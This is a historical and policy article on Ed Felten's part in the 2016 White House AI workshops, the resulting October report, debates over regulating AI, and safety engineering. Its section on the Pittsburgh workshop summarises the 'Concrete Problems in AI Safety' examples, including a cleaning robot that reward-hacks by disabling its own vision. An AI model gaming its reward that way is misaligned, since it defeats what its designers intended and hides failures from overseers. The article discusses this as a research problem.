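# Ed Felten's remarks at the 2016 White House workshops on artificial intelligence

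## The workshops, Felten's part in them and the route to the October report

Edward Felten is a Princeton computer scientist who served in the White House as Deputy US Chief Technology Officer from 2015 to 2017. During 2016 he ran the Obama administration's initiative on artificial intelligence (AI), which included five public workshops between May and July and led to three government documents before the end of the year. In his remarks at the workshops, Felten touched on whether government should regulate AI, how to keep AI systems safe and under human control, and how seriously to take the fear that machines will surpass people. The main report, the National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), came out on 12 October and covers these topics at much greater length, but it is a collective government text and not a record of Felten's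 own words.

Felten came to the job from computer security. He had testified against Microsoft over its dominance of web browsing, fought the recording industry over copy controls and pressed voting-machine companies about their security. He had also been the first Chief Technologist of the Federal Trade Commission, according to Princeton University's short biography, *Edward W. Felten*. In an interview for Princeton's *Returning from Washington, Felten seeks dialogue between technology and policy* (2017), he said that AI was probably what he had spent most time on in the White House, and that he had been "the quarterback" for the initiative. He described the work as running the workshops, briefing officials, setting up a group to coordinate the agencies and producing the reports. His reasons for the effort were industry's intense interest, recent laboratory advances in tasks such as image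 recognition, and public talk about superhuman machines.

Felten's office was part of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which advises the president on science and technology. OSTP also manages the National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates science policy across the executive branch. In May 2016 OSTP chartered the council's Subcommittee on Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence. Felten co-chaired it with Michael Garris, a senior scientist at the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Terah Lyons, a policy adviser in OSTP, was its executive secretary. The subcommittee included representatives of twenty departments and agencies, among them the Department of Education and the Central Intelligence Agency, and of seven White House offices.

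### The announcement of 3 May 2016

Felten announced the workshops and the Subcommittee in a White House blog post, which Robohub's *White House launches public workshops on AI issues* (2016) reprinted the next day. He wrote that today's AI handles only narrow, specific tasks and lacks the general, adaptable intelligence of people, but that its influence is growing. He expected AI to help doctors diagnose and treat disease by finding patterns in data. He also wrote that it might help teachers fit lessons to each pupil, and that self-driving vehicles might save thousands of lives.

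Felten gave less space in his post to the problems. He wrote that AI would create some jobs and phase out others, making retraining programmes more important. He added that AI systems can behave in surprising ways, and that people's growing reliance on them for advice and to operate machinery makes their behaviour harder to predict and control. He listed regulation, privacy and security as matters for the government to consider but made no proposals about them. He did not mention machines of superhuman ability.

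He was more definite about the government's own use of AI. Until the end of the administration, the Subcommittee was to increase the use of AI in public services, for instance by helping agencies run pilot projects. He singled out fields without a strong tradition of using technology, such as social welfare and criminal justice. So from the start, the Subcommittee was to monitor progress in AI, at home and abroad, and encourage agencies to adopt it.

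Felten's contrast between narrow tasks and general intelligence became two defined terms in the October report. Narrow AI addresses particular areas of application, such as strategic games, translation, self-driving vehicles or image recognition. A footnote adds that each problem had so far needed its own methods on top of a common toolkit, so Narrow AI was not a single technique and nobody had managed to extend one solution to intelligent behaviour in general. General AI is a "notional future AI system" whose apparently intelligent behaviour is at least as advanced as a person's across the full range of cognitive tasks. A system that equalled people at most of these tasks but fell short at some would not qualify, and the Subcommittee had no third term for it.

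### The five workshops

OSTP co-hosted every event. The titles below come from the October report. The National Economic Council is the White House office that coordinates economic policy.

| Date (2016) and place | Title | Co-hosts with OSTP |
|---|---|---|
| 24 May, Seattle | AI, Law, and Governance | National Economic Council, University of Washington |
| 7 June, Washington DC | AI for Social Good | Association for the Advancement of AI, Computing Community Consortium |
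| 23 June, Palo Alto | Future of AI: Emerging Topics and Societal Benefit | Stanford University |
| 28 June, Pittsburgh | AI Technology, Safety, and Control | Carnegie Mellon University |
| 7 July, New York | Social and Economic Impacts of AI | National Economic Council, New York University |

The Seattle workshop filled an auditorium at the University of Washington's law school for an afternoon. Lawyers and computer scientists argued over who is responsible when a machine refuses a loan or crashes a car. Boyle (2016), in *White House brings first AI workshop to UW*, reported Felten as saying that the discussion would inform an interagency process and that a public report and a call for comments would follow. According to MIT Technology Review's *What to Do When a Robot Is the Guilty Party* (2016), Felten also said there that the government was nowhere near regulating AI broadly, though it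 is not clear when in the day he said it. *Artificial Intelligence* (2016), a page by the workshop's co-host, the Tech Policy Lab, lists him and his OSTP colleagues as panel speakers and does not mention an opening address.

In Washington, Felten gave welcoming remarks, as did Greg Hager of the Computing Community Consortium, a body that promotes computing research, and David Parkes of Harvard. The Computing Research Association's video page, *Artificial Intelligence for Social Good Speakers*, divides the day into urban computing, environmental sustainability, health and public welfare. Conn (2016), in *The White House Considers the Future of AI*, found the mood very optimistic. Speakers described traffic lights that anticipate traffic, patrol schedules that help stop poachers, and software that tracks individual animals through tourists' photographs. Two White House officials, Roy Austin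 and Lynn Overmann, were more guarded and talked about the problems biased programs cause in criminal justice. The October report's chapter on the public good cites talks from this workshop on combat surgery and urban traffic, and retells the work on whales, turtles and poaching.

The Palo Alto event was part of the Global Entrepreneurship Summit, a US government gathering that Stanford was hosting that week. Stanford professors Russ Altman and Fei-Fei Li chaired the event. Stanford Report's *At Stanford, experts explore artificial intelligence’s social benefits* (2016) reports that 15 speakers addressed an audience of more than 300 over four hours. Megan Smith, the US Chief Technology Officer, gave the keynote for the government. Felten was her deputy, but the article does not mention him. It names only about a third of the speakers, so the omission is weak evidence that he was absent, but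 nothing shows that he was on the programme either.

The Pittsburgh event lasted two days, with a technical workshop on 27 June and a public one on 28 June. Carnegie Mellon University's *Recorded Sessions* lists Felten on both days, in an opening session called "Context" on the first and in the welcome on the second morning. The subject was the safety and control of AI systems, which most of the speakers treated as an engineering problem.

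Felten also spoke at AI Now, the New York event, which consisted of a closed day for about 100 experts and a free public evening. Its themes were inequality, labour, health and ethics. Inverse's *A.I. Policy Is Lagging Way Behind in America* reported his view that people have two responsibilities towards AI, to make its benefits real and to address its risks. He gave the example of algorithms that use data to connect people with affordable housing. GeekWire reported that he praised the city government's use of data analysis and said that the idea of technology benefiting citizens "is what drove the administration to launch" its AI initiative. These are a visiting official's polite remarks, but they closely match the 3 May post, which also puts benefits first and treats government as a user of the technology.

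According to the October report, more than 2,000 people attended the public events in person, and over 3,500 watched the Washington livestream alone. The report does not break down in-person attendance by city. The outside co-hosts also organised separate meetings or conference sessions alongside each workshop, which government staff attended.

Felten's post had promised four workshops, and Fortune (2016) listed them the same day as Seattle, Washington, D.C., Pittsburgh and New York. On 20 June, Stanford Report's *Stanford and White House host experts to discuss future social benefits* (2016) advertised another event, to be held at Stanford three days later with OSTP as co-host. Most people still counted four. OSTP referred to four workshops in an official notice on 27 June, GeekWire left the Stanford event out of the series in its New York story, and the AI Now Institute, which grew out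 of the New York event, still gives the number as four. By September, Felten and Lyons were writing of five events. Nobody seems to have explained the change. Most likely, OSTP co-hosted the Stanford evening for the sake of the summit and then added it to the list because the subject fitted.

### How much of what Felten said survives

The hosts put video of all five events online, but none of the hosts seems to have published a transcript. Only fragments of Felten's remarks have appeared in print.

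MIT Technology Review quoted two sentences from Felten's remarks in Seattle, the second with a gap in the middle, and Boyle paraphrased him. No source quotes his remarks in Washington. *Artificial Intelligence for Social Good* (Wright, 2016) includes a photograph of him giving the welcome but doesn't report what he said, and Conn quoted other people. Two reporters quoted a few phrases from his remarks in New York, but not the same ones.

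Felten spoke twice in Pittsburgh, where the subject was closest to the harder questions about AI, but the only written record is a set of notes by one attendee. The attendee credits Felten with the idea for the conference and gives his opinions in a single sentence, saying that he thought neither "robot apocalypses" nor "mass unemployment" likely. The quotation marks are the attendee's, and the phrases may or may not be Felten's own. The attendee also warned that the notes were a selection of points bearing on the control of very advanced AI, so they give that topic more weight than it had at the workshop. The sentence is probably reliable evidence of Felten's general view, but not of his exact wording or how confident he was.

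Felten's blog posts are complete and signed, but he wrote them as an official announcing government business, and two of the three also carry Lyons's name. He spoke more freely in the April 2017 interview, which he gave after he had left government and knew how the reports had turned out.

### From public comment to the October report

Felten had said in Seattle that the White House would soon ask the public for its views, and Smith repeated the promise at Stanford. The Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) published the notice, *Request for Information on Artificial Intelligence* (2016), on 27 June, after three of the five public workshops had taken place. Respondents had until 22 July, and OSTP would not consider anything longer than 2,000 words.

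The notice listed eleven topics. The first four repeated the themes of the original workshops: law and governance, the public good, safety and control, and social and economic effects. Most of the others concerned research, including the most pressing gaps, the training of scientists, the data sets that would speed up progress, and the use of prizes to encourage useful applications. The eleventh was for anything else. Respondents could address any of the topics. The first entry in the published collection, the Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Request for Information on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), is from a company called Skymind, which addressed four.

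OSTP received 161 responses. In a short post on 6 September, Felten and Lyons (2016) released them all and described the senders as individuals, academics, non-profit organisations and companies. Because this was an open call, answered by people with an interest in the matter, the responses are much better evidence of which arguments were in circulation than of what the public thought. That matters for the October report, where the Subcommittee appeals to a "general consensus" of the commenters on regulation.

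The October report came out about twelve weeks after the call for comments closed. The Subcommittee developed it with contributions from staff at OSTP and other agencies, and the National Science and Technology Council's Committee on Technology reviewed it and concurred. John Holdren, the director of OSTP, signed the covering letter with Smith. The report lists Felten as co-chair of the Subcommittee, and no passage carries an individual byline. His influence was surely large, since he ran the initiative and helped lead the group that drafted the report. But some twenty agencies had an interest in the wording, so a sentence in the report reflects what they could all accept, and it can be taken as Felten's view only where he said the same thing under his own name.

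Felten and Lyons introduced the October report in another White House post, *The Administration's Report on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). They said that the workshops and the comments had helped to inform the report's focus and its 23 recommendations. The *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan*, a companion document released with the report, sets out priorities for federally funded research.

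### Jobs go to the economists

Felten had named jobs among the risks on 3 May, and labour was one of the themes in New York. Jason Furman, who chaired the president's Council of Economic Advisers, also spoke there and published a longer version of his remarks. The summary of the October report included his council's analysis that automation would affect lower-wage jobs most and might widen the pay gap between more and less educated workers. But the report's section on the economy is only one page long, and the Subcommittee recommended a separate White House study.

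That study appeared on 20 December as the Executive Office of the President's *Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy* (2016). Its authors came from Furman's council, OSTP and three other White House offices. They reported estimates that automation threatened between 9 and 47 per cent of jobs over the next decade or two. For comparison, they noted that about 6 per cent of American jobs already disappear every three months as businesses shrink or close, and that slightly more are created. They thought the most plausible outcome was higher wages and more leisure for a wide range of workers, provided that policy helped people through the change. They recommended investing in AI, educating people for new kinds of work, and supporting those who lose their jobs, with stronger measures if the losses turned out to be large. The Pittsburgh attendee attributed broadly the same view to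 Felten, but with far fewer conditions. Felten was not among the five senior officials, including Furman, Holdren and Smith, who signed the covering letter.

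## Regulating products that contain AI, not AI as a whole

At the Seattle workshop, Felten said that the government was "nowhere near the point of broadly regulating AI". Broad regulation means rules on AI research or practice itself, such as a law requiring a licence to train a learning system, or an agency that must certify every algorithm before it can be sold. Safety rules for cars, drones and medical devices are different because they apply to the product whether or not it contains AI, and nothing in Felten's remark suggests that he wanted to relax them. MIT Technology Review quoted him as going on to mention the challenge of keeping AI "safe, controllable, and predictable". Dataversity's *The White House, Artificial Intelligence, and Policymaking*, which words the remark slightly differently, quotes him as saying that AI was "making policy challenges already".

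Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington who helped organise the workshop, said the idea was for government to use "its many other levers", such as coordination among agencies and its power as a buyer. An agency that buys software can write conditions into the contract without waiting for Congress. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence in Seattle, thought it was far too early to talk about regulating AI. He said deep learning, the method behind most of the recent advances, was still "99 percent human work", so people had to take responsibility for what their systems did. He also thought that holding AI back was harmful, because hospital patients were dying from errors that AI could help prevent.

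Etzioni's principle rules out blaming the robot, but it doesn't settle whether the developer, the owner or the user should pay. On such questions, Boyle quoted Bryant Walker Smith, a University of South Carolina law professor who specialises in autonomous vehicles, as saying "It depends." Smith proposed that each company make a public case for the safety of its vehicles, choose measures of safety and keep monitoring them over the life of the system. That suits a technology that changes quickly, but it lets companies choose the measures by which others will judge them, so somebody outside has to be able to tell a good case from a bad one. Several academics backed an "information fiduciary" rule, which would legally require people who collect large amounts of data and use AI to act in good faith. The rule would apply in every industry, so it is closer to broad regulation than anything Calo,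 Etzioni or Smith suggested.

### The procedure in the October report

The Subcommittee took much the same line as Felten. In the National Science and Technology Council's October report, it set out how regulators should proceed when AI turns up in a product that they may already oversee:

1. Assess the risks that the AI may reduce alongside those it may increase.
2. Check whether an existing set of regulations covers the risk.
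3. If so, ask whether those regulations already deal with it well enough, and adapt them if they do not.
4. If the response would raise compliance costs or slow down useful innovations, look for ways to lower those costs without harming safety or fair competition.

Counting the risks that AI removes matters because people doing the same task are often dangerous too. On American roads, about one person dies for every 100 million miles vehicles travel. A regulator who looked only at the new ways a self-driving car can fail might keep a safer car off the road. The Subcommittee said regulators should lower costs for companies only where safety would not suffer, which may have been less than companies hoped for. But it gave no instruction for risks that no existing regulations cover.

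### Cars and drones

The Subcommittee used the Department of Transportation as its example. Within the department, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates aircraft and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regulates cars. Drones already came under the FAA, so the question was how to adapt its rules. A rule that took effect on 29 August 2016 allowed widespread non-recreational flights for the first time. It applied to drones under 55 pounds, flying in daylight, no higher than 400 feet and within sight of a licensed operator. Flights over people remained illegal. The FAA planned to relax these limits as experience showed how to do so safely, and the department was already drafting a proposal to let some very small drones fly over people.

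None of those limits is about AI. The rule also required a human operator, and the FAA had announced no clear path to fully autonomous flight, which is the hardest case. So the drone rule is a good example of an agency loosening restrictions as evidence comes in, but it is little help in predicting how the FAA would judge software that flies the aircraft by itself.

The department came closer to that question with cars. Its Federal Automated Vehicles Policy of September 2016 gave manufacturers a 15-point safety assessment for designing, testing and deploying highly automated vehicles. The assessment was non-binding guidance, much like Smith's public safety case. The department also published a model policy to keep state rules reasonably consistent, and reviewed NHTSA's existing powers. The agency could interpret current rules flexibly, grant limited exemptions for companies to test unusual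 designs, and get unsafe vehicles off the road.

Finally, the department discussed new powers that NHTSA might seek. Adapting existing regulation can make rules tougher as well as looser, and the prospect of new powers had already worried some in the industry. Engine, a startup advocacy group, had complained in a comment published by the Office of Science and Technology Policy of hints that the department might require approval of automated-driving technology before it reached the road.

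Regulators of cars also lacked data. Commercial aviation has systems for sharing incident information across the industry, but the car industry had nothing comparable, and states collected information on non-fatal crashes inconsistently or not at all. The Subcommittee therefore recommended more data sharing. Without that data, it is hard to be confident which risks AI has added to driving and which it has removed. Even so, cars and drones are among the easiest products to regulate this way, because each has an established federal safety regulator and a crash is easy to recognise as harm.

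### Experts inside the agencies

Every step of the procedure requires technical judgement. A regulator without specialists has to take the company's word on what the software does, and may not notice that an old rule no longer fits. The Subcommittee therefore recommended that agencies bring in senior technical experts when they set policy for products with AI, and give them enough "seats at the table" (Recommendation 5). It also recommended that agencies use every available means of hiring and exchanging staff (Recommendation 6). Its example was a programme under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, which lets people move temporarily between federal agencies and universities, state governments and some other bodies.

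Others had asked for much the same. In Seattle, Kate Crawford, a social scientist at Microsoft Research, said that government institutions would need staff who understood the limits and biases of data and AI. X, the Alphabet laboratory then developing self-driving cars, urged the government to invest in sector-specific expertise within existing agencies. X had an obvious interest, since it also wanted more flexible regulation and warned against "early and prescriptive rules". Its support still carries some weight, because better-informed regulators can be stricter as well as more flexible. However, the two recommendations set no staffing targets or deadlines, and agencies would have to compete with industry for the same scarce people.

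### When the government itself uses AI

Some government systems help decide what happens to particular people. Stanford CIS's *White House, University of Washington Co-host Artificial Intelligence Workshop* reproduced remarks in which Calo gave the example of a traveller on the no-fly list. He described software that combs through a mass of information and gives a likelihood that someone is a problem, and asked how that person could appeal with no dossier to look at.

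Under Recommendation 16, federal agencies should take "extra care" that systems used for consequential decisions about individuals are effective and fair, based on verification and validation, meaning evidence that a system meets its specification and does its job. Recommendation 17 extends the idea to state and local governments that buy such systems with federal grants. Agencies awarding the grants should review the grant terms so that the products give results in a "sufficiently transparent fashion" and come with evidence that they work and are fair. This is close to Calo's idea of using purchasing power as a lever, and it could reach local courts and police forces without a new law. Workshop speakers had often cited the risk scores that some judges used in bail and sentencing, after the news organisation ProPublica published evidence of racial bias in one such tool.

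Oddly, only the recommendation on grants mentions transparency. The Subcommittee did not ask for it in recommendation 16, which covers federal agencies' own systems, and neither recommendation gives Calo's traveller a way to appeal. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2018) later called for Congress to set up extensive oversight of federal agencies' use of AI and to require algorithmic transparency, particularly where a system processes personal data.

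### How far the commenters agreed

The Subcommittee's October report described a "general consensus" among commenters that rules on AI as a whole would be "inadvisable at this time". It gives no count of opinions, and its footnote cites only a post by Felten and Lyons. The post with that title on the White House website does not mention regulation.

The figure of 161 counts submissions, including three in a row from one man and the same text sent twice by another. Several entries are only a line or two long, including one that recommends "Clarke's three laws", presumably meaning Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics. A self-described truck driver warned that AI research would destroy jobs, and another individual asked for legislation to put AI in the public domain. So the agreement was not unanimous, but these writers did not make a detailed case for an AI regulator.

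Organisations that opposed AI-specific rules had better arguments. The Software & Information Industry Association, a trade group, pointed out that American discrimination law already applies to statistical methods in lending, insurance, housing and employment. If a method puts a protected group at a disadvantage, regulators and courts can ask whether it serves a legitimate business need and whether a less harmful alternative would serve that need as well. The association's example was a 2007 Federal Trade Commission study of credit-based insurance scores. The scores led to higher premiums for protected groups, but they predicted risk and were not simply a stand-in for race, and the commission found no equally accurate alternative that did less harm. The association thought the scores would probably pass the legal test, but acknowledged that many people still consider them unfair and that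 some states ban them. Existing law can therefore handle an algorithm, but only on questions that legislators have already addressed.

Thierer and Castillo (2016), of the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University, made the general case for letting people experiment by default and dealing with problems as they arise. They listed proposals they opposed, including one scholar's Artificial Intelligence Development Act and another's "FDA for Algorithms", modelled on the agency that approves drugs. Calo himself had proposed a Federal Robotics Commission in 2014, so in his Seattle remark he was describing the workshop's purpose, not rejecting new institutions.

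The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) worries more than most about very advanced AI, but like free-market groups and industry, it advised against "broad regulatory interventions", according to MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety*. It cited experts' uncertainty and the good that AI could do in the near future, and preferred more safety research. The consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton thought a complex regulatory system would be unworkable but suggested approval mechanisms for AI research itself, like those for experiments on human subjects. The Association for the Advancement of AI, a scientific society, wanted the government to consider limits on the speed and scale of automated decisions in some settings, so that people could still oversee them.

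Civil-society groups mostly asked for protection from particular harms. The Center for Democracy & Technology (2016) warned that data analysis could erode civil rights protections in areas such as housing, credit and employment, and wanted better tools for detecting bias. It told FedScoop's *Experts* that it was developing a way for companies to audit themselves. In the same article, Joshua New of the Center for Data Innovation, a technology think tank, called it "preposterous" to make companies publish all their algorithms, though his organisation accepted the need for accountability. The consensus probably did exist that a general regime for AI was premature, but it did not extend to how much existing regulators should demand. When the October report came out, EPIC's *White House Releases Reports on Future of Artificial Intelligence* drew attention to the group's lawsuit against the FAA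 over drones. The procedure depends on regulators acting on the risks they have authority over, and EPIC sued because it thought the FAA had not done so.

### A model that belongs to no single regime

The main objection to regulating by product is that some AI is not made for any particular product. The Subcommittee was writing about Narrow AI, in which each system had its own job and usually an obvious regulator. A large language model of the 2020s can answer medical questions, sort job applications and write software. A flaw in such a model may appear in thousands of products at once, while each regulator sees only the cases in its own field and may have no authority over the developer. If someone uses the model to break into a computer network, there may be no regulated product involved. The missing instruction in the October procedure matters most in cases like these.

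The best reply is that harm comes from particular uses, which sector regulators understand. *Algorithmic accountability* (2018) takes this view, arguing that policymakers should target specific harms through the bodies that already oversee each sector, rather than build a "master regulatory framework for all algorithms", and should hold the operator responsible, meaning whoever deploys the system. If a bank uses a language model to refuse loans, lending law applies regardless of the model's other uses, so the bank has a reason to demand evidence from the developer.

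Regulating products that contain AI works well for loans and jobs, but badly when the operator cannot examine the model or intends harm. Even the software association conceded that discrimination law covers only certain industries. Sector rules are still needed for general-purpose models, but developers also have to bear some duties. That would not contradict what Felten said in Seattle, because his "nowhere near the point" and the Subcommittee's "at this time" were both judgements about 2016.

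### The law since 2016

The European Union regulates both uses of AI and the models themselves. Its AI Act, in force since August 2024, covers AI in products such as medical devices and in sensitive uses such as hiring and credit. It also places duties on the makers of general-purpose models, with stricter ones for the most powerful models. The duties for models began to apply in August 2025. Many of the duties for sensitive uses were due to apply in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them.

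Some American states have also begun to regulate developers directly. California passed a law in September 2025 that requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents, whatever products use their models. New York passed a similar law in December.

Federal policy has stayed closest to the 2016 position, and in some respects has moved further from regulation. Public Knowledge's *Hopes and Fears for President Trump’s AI Action Plan* recounts that President Trump rescinded the Biden administration's executive orders on AI soon after returning to office in 2025. OSTP then asked for comments on a new action plan and received more than 10,000. Paulo Carvão of the Harvard Kennedy School and his co-authors found that the companies that commented broadly favoured light regulation, though with real differences between them, while civil-society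 groups stressed risk and accountability. In September 2025 OSTP asked for comments again, on "regulatory reform" for AI. Richards (2025), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, welcomed the request, while EPIC urged OSTP to withdraw it as a threat to privacy and civil rights. That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflict with federal policy. Congress had not yet passed a general AI law.

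## Safety and control as an engineering problem

In Seattle, Felten named the challenge of keeping AI "safe, controllable, and predictable as it gets smarter". The quotation in MIT Technology Review doesn't include definitions of these terms. On an ordinary reading, a system is safe if it does no unacceptable harm where people use it, controllable if people can direct, correct or stop it, and predictable if they can tell beforehand what it will do.

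A system can be safe, controllable or predictable without being the other two. A soft toy robot that wanders at random and ignores its remote control is safe, but it is neither controllable nor predictable. An experimental self-driving car with a test driver at the wheel is controllable, but it is not predictable if it swerves without warning, and it is not safe if the driver sometimes reacts too late. A factory arm that repeats the same sweep all day and has no stop switch is predictable, but it is not controllable, and it is unsafe because it will hit anyone standing in its way.

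The task becomes harder as AI "gets smarter" because people give more capable systems more important jobs and supervise them less. In *Digital Decision-Making* (2017), his written testimony to a Senate subcommittee, Felten gave a reason for the surprising behaviour he had mentioned in his May 2016 post. He wrote that successful AI does not think like a person and may handle extremely complex situations well while failing on cases that seem easy to us. We usually assume that someone who can do the hard part of a job can also do the easy part, but that assumption is unsafe with AI.

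### Two days in Pittsburgh

According to the attendee, Felten had the idea for the Pittsburgh meeting in 2015. Carnegie Mellon University's *Workshop on Safety and Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2016) explained why the meeting was needed. Many technical leaders had come to think that the main limit on using AI was people's confidence in its safety, and some experts thought that assuring safety mattered more than improving the algorithms. The organisers gave the example of a driverless car passing through highway roadworks on a rainy night. Spice (2016), in *Workshop Explores How Artificial Intelligence Can Be Engineered for Safety and Control*, added that the car might have to get a human driver's attention and hand over control. The problem gets worse if the car's software keeps learning, because its behaviour then changes, or if the car meets other companies' systems that are also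 learning.

William Scherlis, the Carnegie Mellon software researcher who organised the public workshop, saw a "window of opportunity" to build safety into the way engineers design AI while their habits were still forming. Carnegie Mellon hosted the technical day separately, as preparation for the public one. Besides Felten and Scherlis, it lists seven speakers for the first day and 17 for the second. They came from universities, from companies including Google, Microsoft and Uber, and from government bodies such as DARPA and IARPA, which fund research for the military and the intelligence agencies. The attendee estimated the audience at 70 to 100 people at any one time. Most talks were about making near-term systems reliable, especially cars and medical software.

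Andrew Moore, Carnegie Mellon's dean of computer science, said on the first day that the number of things an AI system might do grows too fast for anyone to check them all. He discussed stochastic testing, which runs the system on a large random sample of situations, and theorem proving, which is an attempt to show mathematically that the system cannot do certain things. Attempting a proof often reveals unsafe cases that nobody had considered. Sarah Loos of Google pointed out the next day that such proofs can take a great deal of computing. According to the National Science and Technology Council's account of his talk, Moore favoured testing and argued that, because the algorithms are opaque, developers should make a long list of bad outcomes and write specialised tests to rule them out.

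Such a list covers only what its writers have thought of, and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and Tom Dietterich, then president of the Association for the Advancement of AI, were both concerned with what it leaves out. *Steps Toward Robust Artificial Intelligence* (Dietterich, 2017) distinguishes known unknowns, which a computer can reason about explicitly, from unknown unknowns, which are missing from its models of the world. For example, a self-driving car that can't tell whether the shape ahead is a cyclist or a motorcyclist may slow down. But if it has no category for a sofa that has fallen off a lorry, it may classify the sofa as something else with high confidence.

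Horvitz suggested stacking several models and investigating any problem that appears in even one. Dietterich also favoured running models in parallel, along with broader models and creative searches for flaws, though such searches cannot prove there are none. He proposed that systems identify things in more than one way, such as by an object's owner as well as its purpose. These precautions are sensible, but parallel models help only if they have different blind spots, and models trained on the same data often share blind spots.

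Jason Matheny, the director of IARPA, said that intelligence agencies most need analysis in rare, high-stakes situations, where data are scarce and machine learning does badly. Others hoped that AI safety would succeed where computer security, Felten's own field, had failed. One participant said that a third of attacks exploit security systems themselves, so an extra layer of protection may not always help. On one panel, nobody would say that the government should regulate AI designs, but the speakers wanted it to guide developers and set certification standards.

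### The first bad accident

Moore thought AI could soon save many lives, but he also worried that after a single accident the public might ignore hundreds of lives saved and research might freeze. He mentioned a period of 12 to 24 months. Andrew Grotto, responsible for cybersecurity policy at the National Security Council, compared AI to genetically modified crops in Europe. He thought Europeans had given up large benefits because a few health incidents destroyed their trust. Someone in the discussion pointed out that farmers' fears for their livelihoods had also played a part, and that jobs lost to automation might have the same effect.

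The fear of a backlash gives companies a good reason to prevent accidents, but also a reason to keep quiet about the ones they have. Moore's forecast was too pessimistic. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Uber, which had sent a speaker to the Pittsburgh workshop, suspended its road tests, but AI research as a whole kept growing.

### From the laboratory to the open world

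Dario Amodei, then at Google Brain and later a founder of the AI company Anthropic, spoke on the technical day about *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a paper he had released with five colleagues earlier that month. He wanted researchers to work on problems they could study by experiment in existing systems, which he also thought the best preparation for more advanced ones. The Subcommittee quoted the paper's list of problems at length. All of them concern a robot that cleans houses:

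- Negative side effects: the robot knocks over a vase because it can clean faster that way. Nobody can list everything it should leave alone.
- Reward hacking: a robot that earns its reward when it sees no mess may disable its own vision.
- Scalable oversight: the robot should throw out sweet wrappers but keep a lost phone, and it cannot ask its owners about every object.
- Safe exploration: it may experiment with ways of mopping, but not by putting a wet mop into an electrical socket.
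- Distributional shift: what it learned on a factory floor may be dangerous in an office.

The robot that disables its own vision is doing what its designers rewarded. Measuring how well it earns its reward would therefore not reveal the problem, so somebody has to compare the reward with what the designers wanted.

The Subcommittee used the robot to illustrate the move from the "closed world" of the laboratory to the "open world", where a system meets things its designers did not foresee. Researchers already knew the term "open world"; *AI in Open Worlds* (Dietterich, 2024) cites a 2008 lecture by Horvitz with those words in its title. The Subcommittee described the intelligence of such systems as deep but narrow, and said that progress on giving them common sense was slow. It took this material, like Moore's advice on testing, from talks on the preparatory day, not from the public event.

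The October report states that a system "cannot and should not be deployed" if practitioners cannot reach "justified confidence" that it is safe and controllable, so that using it creates no unacceptable risk of serious harm. Justified confidence has to rest on evidence, so a company's sincere belief in its product is not enough. This is a strong condition for a report that opposed broad regulation, but it is not one of the 23 recommendations, and the Subcommittee did not say how much evidence is required or who should judge it.

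The condition omits Felten's third adjective, predictable. The omission is probably right, because a chess program can be useful and harmless even if its moves surprise its makers. Still, it is hard to gather evidence that a system is safe if you can't predict at least some of what it will do.

### Rare names and rare faces

The Subcommittee regarded fairness and safety as related technical problems. In both, developers try to avoid unintended outcomes and to produce evidence that they are unlikely. The Subcommittee borrowed an example from the computer scientist Moritz Hardt, who imagined a model that distinguishes real names from false ones. Some online services use such models to cancel accounts. False names are often fanciful, so the model might learn to flag any first name that appears only once.

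Suppose that 99,000 genuine users belong to a majority and 1,000 to an ethnic minority, and that each group chooses at random from its own 1,000 equally popular first names. Each majority name will appear about 99 times. But about 370 people in the minority will have a first name that no other user shares, and the model will flag all of them. It will still classify 99.6 per cent of the genuine users correctly. These errors occur because the minority is small, even though nobody singled it out and the data represent the population accurately. Hardt also noted that models tend to become more accurate with more examples, which again favours the larger group.

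The Subcommittee also cited a real case, in which a photo-captioning program labelled some close-ups of dark-skinned faces "gorilla", although tests had shown that it was accurate on a high percentage of all photos. A good average can hide rare but serious failures, whether insults or crashes, and developers can find them only by deliberately testing rare cases. Everyone recognises a crash, but no test can settle disagreements about what is fair, such as those over credit-based insurance scores.

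### Three hundred million miles

For driverless cars, we can calculate how much evidence justified confidence would take. Suppose a company wants to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that its driverless fleet does no worse than the ordinary American rate of one death per 100 million miles. If the fleet causes r deaths per mile on average, the chance that it covers n miles without a death is about e^(−rn). The company has to drive far enough without a death that a fleet with the ordinary death rate would have only a 5 per cent chance of doing the same. Setting e^(−rn) equal to 0.05 makes rn about 3, so at the ordinary rate n is about 300 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would need nearly 14 years to cover that distance.

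That assumes nobody dies. With one death, the company would need about 474 million miles to make the same claim. A fleet exactly as safe as ordinary traffic would fail the test 95 per cent of the time, and even one ten times safer would have about a one in four chance of at least one death within 300 million miles.

The total also provides little evidence about particular conditions. If one mile in 10,000 runs through roadworks on a rainy night, 300 million miles include only 30,000 such miles. When the company updates its software, its evidence comes from a version it no longer runs, although much of that evidence may still apply if the change is small.

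A company cannot finish this test before it puts a large number of cars on the road, so it needs other kinds of evidence first. Minor crashes are much more common than deaths, and near misses are more common still. The Subcommittee noted that establishing safety takes more miles without consistent reports of these incidents. Simulations and specialised tests can repeat a rare situation thousands of times, but only if somebody has thought of it. These kinds of evidence support an argument that the death rate is low, which safety engineers call a safety case, but none of them measures the rate directly.

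### Can engineers check what nobody specified?

Engineers who build aircraft, bridges and power plants have long experience of making such arguments, and the Subcommittee wanted AI developers to learn from them. It wrote that the practice of AI could still be "as much art as science". It explained that engineering fields typically start as a craft, then develop commercial production and rules of thumb, and finally acquire rigorous methods and well-established theory. In Recommendation 19, it said that AI professionals, safety professionals and their professional societies should work together towards "a mature field of AI safety engineering", but it assigned no task to the government.

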